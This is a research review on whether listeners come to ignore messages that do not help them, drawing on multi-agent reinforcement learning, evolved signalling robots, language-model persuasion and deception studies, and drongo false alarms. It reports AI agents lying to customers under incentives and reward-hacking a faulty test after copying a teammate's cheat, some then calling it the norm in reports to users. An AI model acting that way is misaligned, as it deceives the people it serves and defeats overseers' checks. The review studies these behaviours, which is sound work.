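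The "would ignore it" argument has two steps, and these results contradict only the second. A listener can ignore a bare message, since the best policy in these tasks needs no messages. But training a listener on its own reward doesn't ensure that it will respond only to messages that help it. A network may react to useless messages for much of its training and still depend on them at the end. While the messages match the situation, a listener that relies on them can get as much reward as one that relies on its own view, so training doesn't discourage this reliance. By the time the speaker changes its rule, the listener is no longer learning.

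However, one of Lu and colleagues' comparisons favours the defence. They also tried an older method in which the speaker learned at the same time as the listener. This speaker could change its rule during training and learn directly from its effects on the current listener, but the listener still learned to ignore the channel. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to planning, because the older method did not account for how the listener would change over the long run. The speakers in Jaques and colleagues' experiment also learned alongside their listeners, so their situation was closer to this one, in which the messages lost their effect.

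### How much conflict communication survives

A listener loses nothing by ignoring Lu and colleagues' speaker. But when a speaker knows something the listener needs, a listener that ignores it loses that information. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a comparison of game theory and reinforcement learning, game theorists mainly ask whether informative communication in such a channel is self-enforcing. Crawford and Sobel predicted that less information would pass as the speaker's and listener's interests diverged.

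Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested whether standard learning algorithms could produce communication between agents that partly compete. The speaker sees its target on a circle and sends a message, and the listener then chooses a point on the circle. The listener's target lies a fixed angle away from the speaker's, and each agent loses more the farther the chosen point is from its own target. Their interests match when the angle between the targets is 0° and are directly opposed when it is 180°. Without a channel, each agent misses its target by an average of 90°.

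Both agents learned from their own losses, and they communicated more when their interests were more closely aligned. They could communicate under partial conflict, but almost no information passed between them once the conflict reached about 120°. Listeners therefore learned to trust the speaker somewhat when the conflict was moderate and to largely ignore it when the conflict was severe. This is good evidence for the defence in the case it fits best, with one speaker, one listener and a stable conflict that both can learn about.

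The result also shows why passing information doesn't prove that both agents benefit. A listener that knew the speaker's target exactly would go to its own target, and the speaker would miss by the full angle between the two. When that angle is above 90°, the speaker would therefore do better if the listener guessed. Any information still passed at angles between 90° and 120° might help one agent and harm the other, or help both if the listener chose a point between the two targets. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguished communication from manipulation for this reason, and extended earlier measures to competitive games.

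They also returned to the negotiation game in which Cao and colleagues' selfish agents had failed to use the channel, and found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. When they modified the game to hide one agent's proposals from the other, competing agents learned to communicate. The original game had given selfish agents too little reason to communicate, so the earlier failure did not show that they cannot learn to.

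### A selfish newcomer in a cooperative team

The agents in the circle game learned together from the start. A speaker may have a much better chance of influencing listeners if it joins them after they have learned to trust one another. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained cooperative teams whose members shared what they saw with neighbours. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward while the other members' policies stayed fixed.

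The newcomer's messages were lists of numbers, and its training used the other agents' policies to calculate how changing a message would change their actions. The newcomer then adjusted its messages to encourage actions that had brought it more reward than expected. Under an influence reward, it would instead have earned reward for any change in the other agents' actions, whether or not it benefited.

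The researchers used three grid tasks. In the first, six agents earned reward for being the first to visit any free cell. The second was the same, except that only free cells on the right-hand side counted. In the third, 16 agents had to reach and stay at their own goals without sharing a cell. The table gives average returns per agent over 100 test runs, before and after the team relearned. "Silent" means that the newcomer could not send messages but the others still could.

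| Task and agents | Newcomer silent | Newcomer sends, team fixed | Newcomer sends, team relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells: newcomer | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| All cells: each teammate | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Right-hand cells: newcomer | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Right-hand cells: each teammate | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals: newcomer | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| Reaching goals: each teammate | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

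While the team's policies were fixed, sending messages more than doubled the newcomer's return in two tasks and more than tripled it in the third, but its teammates did worse in all three. In the two cell-visiting tasks, the messages barely changed the total return of all six agents, which fell from 339 to 332 in the first and stayed at 265 in the second. A researcher who looked only at the group's total, as in some of the evidence for influence rewards, would have missed the exploitation.

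To check what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent had seen. The reconstructions were largely accurate for cooperative agents, but the newcomer's messages produced a false picture of which cells it had visited. By the team's signaling code, the newcomer was lying, although a listener that knew its habits might have interpreted its messages correctly. The newcomer simply disregarded its teammates' rewards; nobody had designed it to deceive them. When the agents did not compete for resources, its messages made no difference to performance.

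Once the team could learn again, it recovered to roughly the level of a fully cooperative team, and the newcomer did worse than if it could not send messages at all. This supports the claim that listeners who keep learning can stop a speaker from exploiting them. But Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so the team seems to have adapted to a newcomer whose policy no longer changed. A newcomer that kept learning might have found new ways to mislead the team. While the team could not learn, the newcomer exploited it enough that a system deployed without further learning could suffer badly.

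### Robots that stayed attracted to a misleading light

Some older experiments followed speakers and listeners that adapted together for hundreds of generations. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) used selection instead of reinforcement learning. They simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained one point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also emit blue light, which the others could see, without losing points.

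Only eight robots fitted around the food at once, so a robot that attracted others there might lose its own place. Each robot had a simple neural network whose 30 connection weights came from its genes. The weights did not change during a robot's lifetime, so listeners adapted only because high-scoring robots passed on their genes.

The researchers varied whether colony members were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations per run, and compared the results with colonies whose blue lights were disabled. The Cleanup and Harvest experiment lacked this kind of control without a communication channel.

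In three of the combinations, blue light raised the colonies' scores. For example, when selection acted on colonies of identical robots, light marked the food in 12 runs and the poison in eight. Colonies that marked the food averaged 259.6 points, and those that marked the poison averaged 197.0. A useful code can persist even when a better one exists. None of these colonies switched codes in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed only how it signalled or only how it responded would have disrupted communication.

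The fourth combination used unrelated robots and selected the best individuals, so each robot competed with its listeners. In all 20 runs, robots came to emit blue light mainly when they were far from the food. These colonies scored significantly lower than colonies whose lights were disabled. Yet in 17 of the 20 runs, robots tended to move towards blue light instead of ignoring or avoiding it.

Floreano and colleagues suggested that the robots' attraction to blue light evolved before the misleading signals did. At first, the robots produced blue light at random. Robots that found the food stayed there, so more blue light came from that area, and moving towards it helped others find food. Once this response had become common, a robot could reduce competition by emitting light elsewhere. The attraction weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, which suggests that selection was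 gradually acting against it. But on average the robots had continued to respond to the light, even though their colonies did worse than colonies that couldn't signal.

These listeners also could not identify an unreliable speaker, because the robots' sensors measured the amount of blue light in each of four directions but not which robot had produced it. A robot that misled others made them less willing to follow blue light from any robot, without damaging its own reputation in particular. Jaques and colleagues' argument depends on unreliable speakers losing influence, and this pressure is weak if listeners cannot tell speakers apart.

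### Why information did not disappear completely

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined this process in more detail, again using unrelated robots that competed for food. In one experiment, the robots always emitted blue light at random. In the other, the rate at which they emitted it could evolve.

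The researchers measured how well the direction of the strongest blue light predicted the direction of the food. Their index was 0 if the light gave no information and 1 if it indicated the direction perfectly. When light emission could evolve, the index rose to 0.12 by generation 16, as robots gathered around the food. The index then fell sharply as robots that produced less light near the food left more descendants.

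However, the information never disappeared completely, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light through generation 500. On a scale from −1 (always repelled) to 1 (always attracted), their average response from generation 36 onwards was 0.06, compared with about 0.2 when the robots emitted light at random. The listeners had therefore come to rely on the light much less, without learning to ignore it.

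Mitri and colleagues explained this as a feedback loop between speakers and listeners. When robots were strongly attracted to blue light, a robot that emitted light near the food drew many competitors, so selection strongly favoured hiding the information. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so emitting light near the food drew fewer competitors and selection for hiding the information weakened. The data supported this account, although the link between attraction and the strength of selection was significant in only 11 of the 20 runs.

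The remaining robots differed widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never emitted light near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half of the time they were there. About a third were repelled by blue light, and about another third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average. Describing the whole population as "partly trusting" therefore hides these differences.

These robots benefited when others failed to find the food, so they gained by concealing its location. A robot rewarded for influence would instead gain by attracting others, with a larger reward for a stronger response. It might reveal the food more often, but it would also have a reason to emit light where there was no food.

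*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* concludes that a swarm performs better on its designer's task when each robot's interests are more closely aligned with the group's welfare. This broader conclusion fits Floreano and colleagues' results.

### More recent experiments

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies cheap talk between parties with different interests. It replaces the rational speaker in the economists' model with one that uses Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward each choice will bring. In the version the paper mainly considers, the speaker favours messages with high estimates but sometimes tries others. The paper attributes rich communication to this kind of learning, so it is relevant to whether results about fully rational speakers apply to learning agents.

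*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) uses an evolutionary model instead. Each player first sends a free signal of cooperation or stays silent, then decides whether to help the other player. Possible strategies include signaling cooperation but never helping, helping only after receiving a signal, and always helping. The model therefore allows false signals and listeners that stop trusting them, but the signals are about what a player will do, not facts that only the speaker can see.

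Language models also misreport selectively. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent received the true values of several cells in a grid and reported them to a second agent, which chose first and had no other information about the values. The first agent frequently misreported them, but usually by small amounts, such as reporting a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. These reports were believable but could still lead the second agent to choose a worse cell. This is similar to the room for occasional lies in the earlier calculations, although these agents were not small networks learning a code from nothing.

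### What small simulated agents can and cannot show

Simulations are good at establishing causes because researchers can silence one speaker, stop the listeners from learning, or repeat an entire history with the channel disabled. Without interpreting the agents' intentions, Blumenkamp and Prorok could therefore attribute the newcomer's gains to its messages, and Floreano and colleagues could show that blue light had made their competing colonies worse off.

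The speed at which listeners adapted in these experiments is harder to apply elsewhere, because five hundred generations of robots do not correspond to any particular number of training steps for a larger network or to any period of use by people. The experiments show that listeners can take a long time to stop responding, but not how long another listener will take. Small networks may also adapt poorly for reasons that do not affect larger ones, and larger networks may have learned more habits for a speaker to exploit.

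Words such as "lying" and "deception" also need care, because a robot that shines a light away from food may mislead its competitors without representing what they believe. *After 150 years of watching*, a discussion of research on animal behaviour, cites the robot experiments as evidence that very simple systems can develop behaviour that functions as deception. It therefore recommends comparing how complex the behaviour is and how widely an agent can use it, instead of asking only whether deception occurs.

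None of these experiments rewarded the speaker for influence itself, which is their most important limit as evidence about influence rewards. An experimenter could test such a reward by giving it to Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer, letting the newcomer and its teammates keep learning, and varying how quickly each side adapts. Comparing the teammates' returns with those of a team whose newcomer is silent would show whether the reward makes exploitation more common and how fast the teammates must learn to prevent it.

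## Experiments with language models rewarded for moving an audience

Some experiments with language models reward the speaker for its effect on an audience, but they put the listener in a weaker position than Jaques and colleagues' listeners, who kept learning from their own results. A person who reads a sales pitch usually gets no such correction. They may deal with the seller only once and may never find out which sentence was untrue. A language model with fixed parameters gets no correction either, unless someone retrains it or the evidence appears in the text it is reading.

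Falsehood is easier to study here than with invented symbols because researchers can check the messages against the facts and count the false ones. But this count leaves out misleading omissions, like those of the company agents that hid their real reasons.

User approval is a common reward of this kind. A user can approve of an answer before finding out whether it helped, so approval partly measures the answer's effect on the user instead of its usefulness. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on human feedback can teach models to manipulate vulnerable users (Williams and colleagues) and to mislead the people who evaluate them (Wen and colleagues). Later experiments have measured how much falsehood increases when a model learns from an audience's choices.

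### Training on the choices of simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences in three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. The model wrote two messages for each source, and an audience of 20 chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played every audience member, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

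In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to reproduce whichever message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience never learned anything, and its members chose between messages without using the product or being governed by the candidate, so a false claim could not harm them. After training, for example, one pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

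El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task. The audience chose between the two models' messages, and GPT-4o checked each message for several problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and problem | Model | Gain in wins | Flagged before | Flagged after |
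|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: numbers not in source | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: numbers not in source | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections: populist language | Llama | 4.9 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: numbers not in source | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
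| Social media: numbers not in source | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Most of the problems became more common, but the paper's headline percentages make the increases look larger than they are. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is a rise from about 23 pitches to 27. The abstract also pairs this 14.0% with a 6.3% increase in sales that came from a different training method. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

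The checks also measured different things. The disinformation check only tested whether a message contained a number that was not in the source. It would flag a post that changed a death toll of "at least 78" to 80, but also one that added a correct figure from elsewhere. It would miss a false statement without a number. The populism check searched for charged phrases such as "take back", so it measured rhetoric more than falsehood.

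False claims can explain only part of the trained models' success. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches from the trained Llama model as misrepresentation. Even if every flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, these pitches would account for less than half of the model's 5.9-point gain. By the same reasoning, invented numbers could account for at most 4.8 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained on social media. The rest must come from something these checks did not count as false, such as a livelier style or a better choice of true details.

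El and Zou also tested the sales result on people. In 925 choices between pairs of pitches, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the rate in the simulation. There were only 49 pairs, so at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, about one of the trained model's pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. The participants therefore probably responded mainly to other changes. The test confirms that the training made pitches more appealing to people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people reward lies.

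The comparison with an untrained model also leaves the cause of the extra falsehood uncertain. Training a model on its own writing may make it less accurate even if nobody selects the writing for its appeal. A better control would be a third model trained on messages picked at random or rejected by the audience. If falsehood rose just as much in that model, the audience's preferences would not be the cause.

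El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different imaginary audience, describing each member by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of with a biography. Training worked about as well or better at winning over this audience, but it did less harm. The share of flagged messages rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and problem, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but invented numbers in election statements did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

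### Choosing replies that change people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model that was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between those who spoke with the persuading model and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

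One of their methods came close to an influence reward. They trained a separate reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn, the speaker wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method did not change the speaker's parameters. The reward model also counted only movement towards an assigned position, whereas Jaques and colleagues' reward counts a change in any direction.

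A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows how several changes to the speaker affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models: choose replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
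| Open-weight models: imitate earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o: use the March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama-3.1-405B: instruct it to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Choosing replies for their predicted effect therefore made the models somewhat more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Imitating successful conversations made them more accurate and had no clear effect on persuasion. So training models to imitate winning messages, as El and Zou's method also did, need not increase falsehood. The effect may depend on whose messages the model copies, since the persuasive conversations here came from a range of models and the larger ones tended to be both more persuasive and more accurate.

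The models persuaded people mainly by making more factual claims. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. If the counts were 25 and 10, the instruction to use facts raised the number of accurate claims per conversation from about 8 to 15 and the number of inaccurate ones from about 2 to 10.

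Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product and did not cause the persuasion. When they told a model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people significantly more. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Larger or more carefully chosen lies might have had a clearer effect.

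Falsehoods can become common even when they are only a by-product of optimising hard for persuasion. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4. The combination would also produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to between six and seven.

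Participants had little chance to learn which claims to distrust, because conversations lasted nine minutes on average and the fact-checking took place afterwards. In the experiment that followed people up, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained after a month. The results do not show whether participants' factual beliefs became more or less accurate overall, or whether anyone benefited from the change in opinion. Participants were also paid to take part, so they may have listened to a political argument for longer than they would outside a study.

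In this experiment, the researchers assigned the model a side, so its task involved telling selective truths. It could mislead a participant with entirely accurate arguments by leaving out the other side's best ones, and a count of inaccurate claims would not detect this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with lay people, successful amateur persuaders and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive, but this result doesn't show whether they were more or less honest than the people.

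### Lies about what a customer is owed

A false claim can come from ignorance or from an attempt to mislead, and neither El and Zou nor Hackenburg and colleagues separated the two. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* separated them with a benchmark, KnownLieBench, in which a language model works as a customer-service agent. The agent first answers a neutral question about what the company's policy entitles a customer to, and the researchers score it for deception only if it answers correctly.

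The agent then talks to a simulated customer, with private instructions that give it a reason to deny the claim. In one case, the instructions state that cash refunds to customers' cards count heavily against the agent's performance, but they do not tell it to lie. Another model, GPT-5.1, judges the conversation and must quote any false claim exactly. Some of these lies are about an invented fee or deadline, which the neutral question did not cover. The researchers also reported results without the incentive for most of the models, and none of these models lied in more than 2.1% of such conversations.

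With the incentive, the 18 models lied in about a quarter of cases on average. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. The conflict of interest was therefore enough to make many models deceive customers without further training or an instruction to lie.

The researchers next tested whether training would change how often Llama-3.1-8B lied. An outcome reward favoured either the result the company preferred, such as store credit, or the result the customer was owed. A deception-graded reward favoured either lying or honesty, as judged by GPT-5.1. The model learned by imitating its best conversations or by comparing better ones with worse ones. With the outcome reward, they also tried a third method, in which the model kept generating new conversations as it learned.

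| Reward and method | Before training | Rewarded for the company's side | Rewarded for honesty or the customer's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: imitation | 51% | 52% | 40% |
| Outcome: comparison | 51% | 50% | 45% |
| Outcome: new conversations | 51% | 53% | 49% |
| Deception-graded: imitation | 47% | 52% | 45% |
| Deception-graded: comparison | 47% | 55% | 46% |

The table gives the share of cases in which the model lied under the company's incentive. The only statistically clear change was a drop from 51% to 40% after training the model to imitate conversations in which customers received what they were owed. None of the training on the company's side clearly increased lying.

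These results are only limited evidence that models do not readily learn to lie for a reward. The untrained model reached the company's preferred result in only 10% of its conversations and gave customers what they were owed in 49%, so a model trained on the company's version of the reward had far fewer successes to learn from. The researchers trained only small add-ons to the model's parameters, ran each version twice and did not adjust the training settings to get the largest effect. The third method ran for only 50 training steps. The results are also compatible with sizeable increases. For the comparison method with the deception-graded reward, the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 1 point to an increase of 15. In that part of the experiment, GPT-5.1 supplied both the reward and the final judgment, so any errors it made would affect both.

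The agent could also earn the outcome reward without influencing anyone. It issued the refund or store credit itself, so it could get the company's reward by telling the customer the truth and then withholding the refund. El and Zou's models could win only if the audience chose their message. Requiring the customer to agree to the store credit would better test a reward for influence.

Training also made the model's lies succeed more often. In conversations without the company's incentive, 41% of its lies succeeded before it imitated conversations chosen with the deception-graded reward. Afterwards, 77% succeeded when the reward had favoured lying and 76% when it had favoured honesty. The researchers therefore attribute the increase to training on these conversations, not to which behaviour the reward favoured. El and Zou could not rule out this kind of effect because they had no model trained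 on other messages.

The simulated customers' trust in the agent varied on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the 11 models that lied most, agents lied about equally often to trusting and distrustful customers, but their lies succeeded about 58% of the time when trust was high and 18% when it was low. Customers carried their trust from one conversation to the next. Under the researchers' rule for updating it, a customer with a trust of 0.85 would drop to about 0.37 after catching a lie but rise to 0.86 after missing one. This rule is an assumption rather than a finding about people, but it illustrates why the "listeners would ignore it" argument works only if a harmful message leaves the listener with some evidence of the harm.

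### When agents read one another's work

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how language models that receive messages from other models respond when a teammate breaks the rules. The 17 experiments show how easily a message can change the behaviour of a listener whose parameters are fixed. The speakers were not rewarded for influence, so the experiments do not show which messages that reward would produce.

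Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code required a wrong answer. The instructions told the agent not to write code just to pass a test, and to report a task it could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its code produce that wrong answer anyway. When working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated.

Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record, the share of Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. The same addition raised cheating among GPT-5.6 Terra agents from 17% to 58%, and among GPT-4.1 agents from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Luna's high starting rate came partly from a sentence explaining that the system accepts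 code that passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison with no teammate's cheat to copy, agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases without that sentence and 30 of 68 with it.

The cheater's code was a truthful message, because it did pass the faulty test. It was also useful to an agent whose only aim was to have its work accepted, but it harmed the person who had set the task and forbidden cheating. Retraining the agents on acceptance would strengthen their response to such messages, because the messages help them get their work accepted.

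Rejected cheats could still lead other agents to cheat. When another model reviewed the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents learn two things from a cheat in the record: that cheating is allowed, and a working method for doing it. A rejection tells them cheating isn't allowed, but they can still see the method.

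Cheating also spread among agents that each saw the code of only six neighbours. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated in each, along with 64 agents that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating that spreads on one task does not always carry over to the next.

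### Whether honest warnings stop the spread

An honest agent could post a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. How well this worked depended on whether the system had already accepted the cheat.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled cheat, no warning | 54 of 84 |
| Unlabelled cheat, one warning | 18 of 84 |
| Six teammates, one unlabelled cheat, no warning | 61 of 80 |
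| Six teammates, one unlabelled cheat, one warning | 12 of 80 |
| Six teammates, one unlabelled cheat, two warnings | 2 of 80 |
| Accepted cheat, one warning | 82% |

Warnings worked well before acceptance, and a second warning prevented nearly all the remaining cheating. After acceptance, most agents cheated despite a warning. In the networks, where cheats had no labels, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. A warning written as a note above an honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference, perhaps because agents gave more weight to the working code around it.

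A speaker could get an influence reward for posting either a cheat or a warning. Suppose it adds an accepted cheat to the record half the time, and Luna agents respond at Vaid's rates of 96% with the cheat and 44% without it. The speaker would receive about 0.27 bits per occasion. If it instead posted a warning half the time, in the first situation in the table, it would receive about 0.14 bits. These figures are this report's own calculations and combine two different settings, so their exact ratio means little. But the reward would give the speaker no reason to prefer the warning, even though only the warning helps agents follow their instructions.

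Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found smaller effects from a message that described a cheat without showing any code. They placed 1,260 agents in teams of three and gave each team a similar faulty test and a scripted fourth member. They randomly assigned this member to post that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", to post that it had reported the problem honestly, or to stay silent.

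Overall, 62.9% of agents cheated with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a cheating one and 55.7% with an honest one, but the rates differed widely between models. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, the cheating teammate's message raised the rate from 78.3% to 98.3%, and the honest teammate's message lowered it to 45.0%. The two Claude models never cheated, although nearly all of their agents read the message. The messages could not influence GPT-5.6 Sol, which always cheated and never opened the chat, usually because it had written the expected answer into its code before the teammate posted anything.

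Agents also repeated the teammate's excuse. Of those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal or common practice after the cheating message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Some called it the team's "norm", although the only evidence for this was one sentence from one teammate. Some also repeated the claim to the user in their final reports.

Ozer and colleagues told half the teams that a human auditor would review the chat. Agents in those teams discussed their tasks more often, although the instructions forbade it. Most posts in the experiment pointed out the faulty test, so some agents may have treated the auditor as someone to inform. Agents told about the auditor were not clearly more likely to report a teammate's cheating.

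### Falsehood, selective truth or a change of style

Rewarding a language model for its effect on an audience reliably changes how it writes. Most of the messages that El and Zou's models used to win over audiences contained no detectable falsehood, and Hackenburg and colleagues' more persuasive models made more factual claims. Some of this change may be harmless or helpful. For example, a clearer description can persuade a customer to buy something that suits them, and a relevant fact can give a voter a good reason to change their mind.

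False claims also became more common in several of the experiments, by widely varying amounts. The reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Invented numbers nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, from a low starting rate, but fell in Llama's. A plausible explanation is that a reward for effect favours confident, specific and numerous claims, whether or not they are true, and the model produces false ones when it runs out of true ones or when nobody checks. A conflict of interest adds a more direct reason to lie. In KnownLieBench, for example, some models denied customers refunds that the models knew were due.

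Selective truth may be the most common result, but these experiments cannot show how common it is because they mostly checked for false, unsupported or inflammatory statements. KnownLieBench recorded omissions, but only in conversations that already contained a lie. Omissions appeared in 88% of the lies about security deposits and 86% of those about vehicle recalls. To measure selective truth in an otherwise honest message, a researcher would have to list the facts that matter to the listener's decision and check which ones the speaker left out. A reward for moving the listener's beliefs towards the truth would also have to account for those missing facts.

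Only part of the evidence for harm depends on simulated audiences. El and Zou's results for invented numbers and unsafe encouragement changed when they described the simulated people differently, and they point out that real users could use outside knowledge to punish fabrication. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found the loss of accuracy in attempts to persuade real people. Neither experiment let a listener deal with the same speaker long enough to discover its mistakes.

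Simulated listeners will also be less artificial if people start to send language models to shop or negotiate for them, as El and Zou expect, because a speaker trained on such listeners would then face the same kind of listener in use. How well those listeners resisted the speaker would depend on their own training and on the task. GPT-5.5 lied to no customers under KnownLieBench's incentive, but GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer, cheated in all of Ozer and colleagues' teams.

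## Field observation: animal alarm calls and engagement-ranked feeds

The listeners in the experiments so far had little time to adapt or little to lose. A person who discussed politics with a language model for nine minutes risked almost nothing by believing it. A wild animal that misjudges an alarm call can lose a meal or its life, and it hears such calls every day. People who read ranked feeds have had years to learn what to scroll past. If listeners eventually ignore messages that do not help them, we should see it in these two settings.

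This realism comes with a loss of control. Observers cannot rerun a species' history without its calls or choose what the sender gains. The senders here also gain from particular reactions, whereas an influence reward is given for any change in the listener's behaviour. A bird that steals food gains nothing if its victim flees without dropping any, and a platform that sells attention gains nothing from a post that persuades someone to close the app. The sender would earn an influence reward in both cases. Field evidence can show how long unhelpful messages keep their effect, but it is therefore a poor guide to which messages an influence reward would produce.

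### A bird that gives false alarms to steal food

The fork-tailed drongo is an African bird that catches some of its own food and steals some from other animals. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower et al., 2014) reports on a study of 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. The birds spent over a quarter of their time following other species, including meerkats and pied babblers, which are group-living birds that feed mostly on the ground. When a drongo sees a predator, it gives an alarm call, and nearby animals run or fly to cover. A drongo may also give an alarm when there is no predator but another animal has found something large to eat. If the animal flees without the food, the drongo takes it. In 847.5 hours of observing individual drongos, the researchers saw 688 attempted thefts, or about one every 74 minutes.

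According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, reporting on Tom Flower's 2011 study, drongos gave about three false alarms for every true one. That ratio may not hold everywhere, since *Facultative response to a kleptoparasite by the cooperatively breeding pied babbler* (Ridley and Raihani, 2007) described the false alarms as occasional.

The drongos' false alarm calls sounded the same as their true ones. When Flower played recordings to meerkats and babblers, the animals were as likely to abandon their food after a false alarm as after a true one. Non-alarm drongo calls did not have this effect.

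Theft supplied 23% of the drongos' food by weight, according to Flower et al., and National Geographic reported that about half of the thefts in the 2011 study involved a false alarm. If thefts with and without a false alarm brought in similar amounts of food, false alarms would account for roughly 12% of the drongos' food.

### Why the victims keep fleeing

An animal that flees from a false alarm loses a meal, while one that ignores a true alarm may die. In the earlier alarm calculation, a listener that lost ten times as much by staying as by fleeing would tolerate nine false alarms in ten. By the same reasoning, if one alarm in four is true, a babbler should flee when its average loss from ignoring a true alarm is more than roughly four times the value of the food it would abandon. If one ignored true alarm in 100 ends in death, fleeing is better as long as the babbler's life is worth more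 than about 400 meals.

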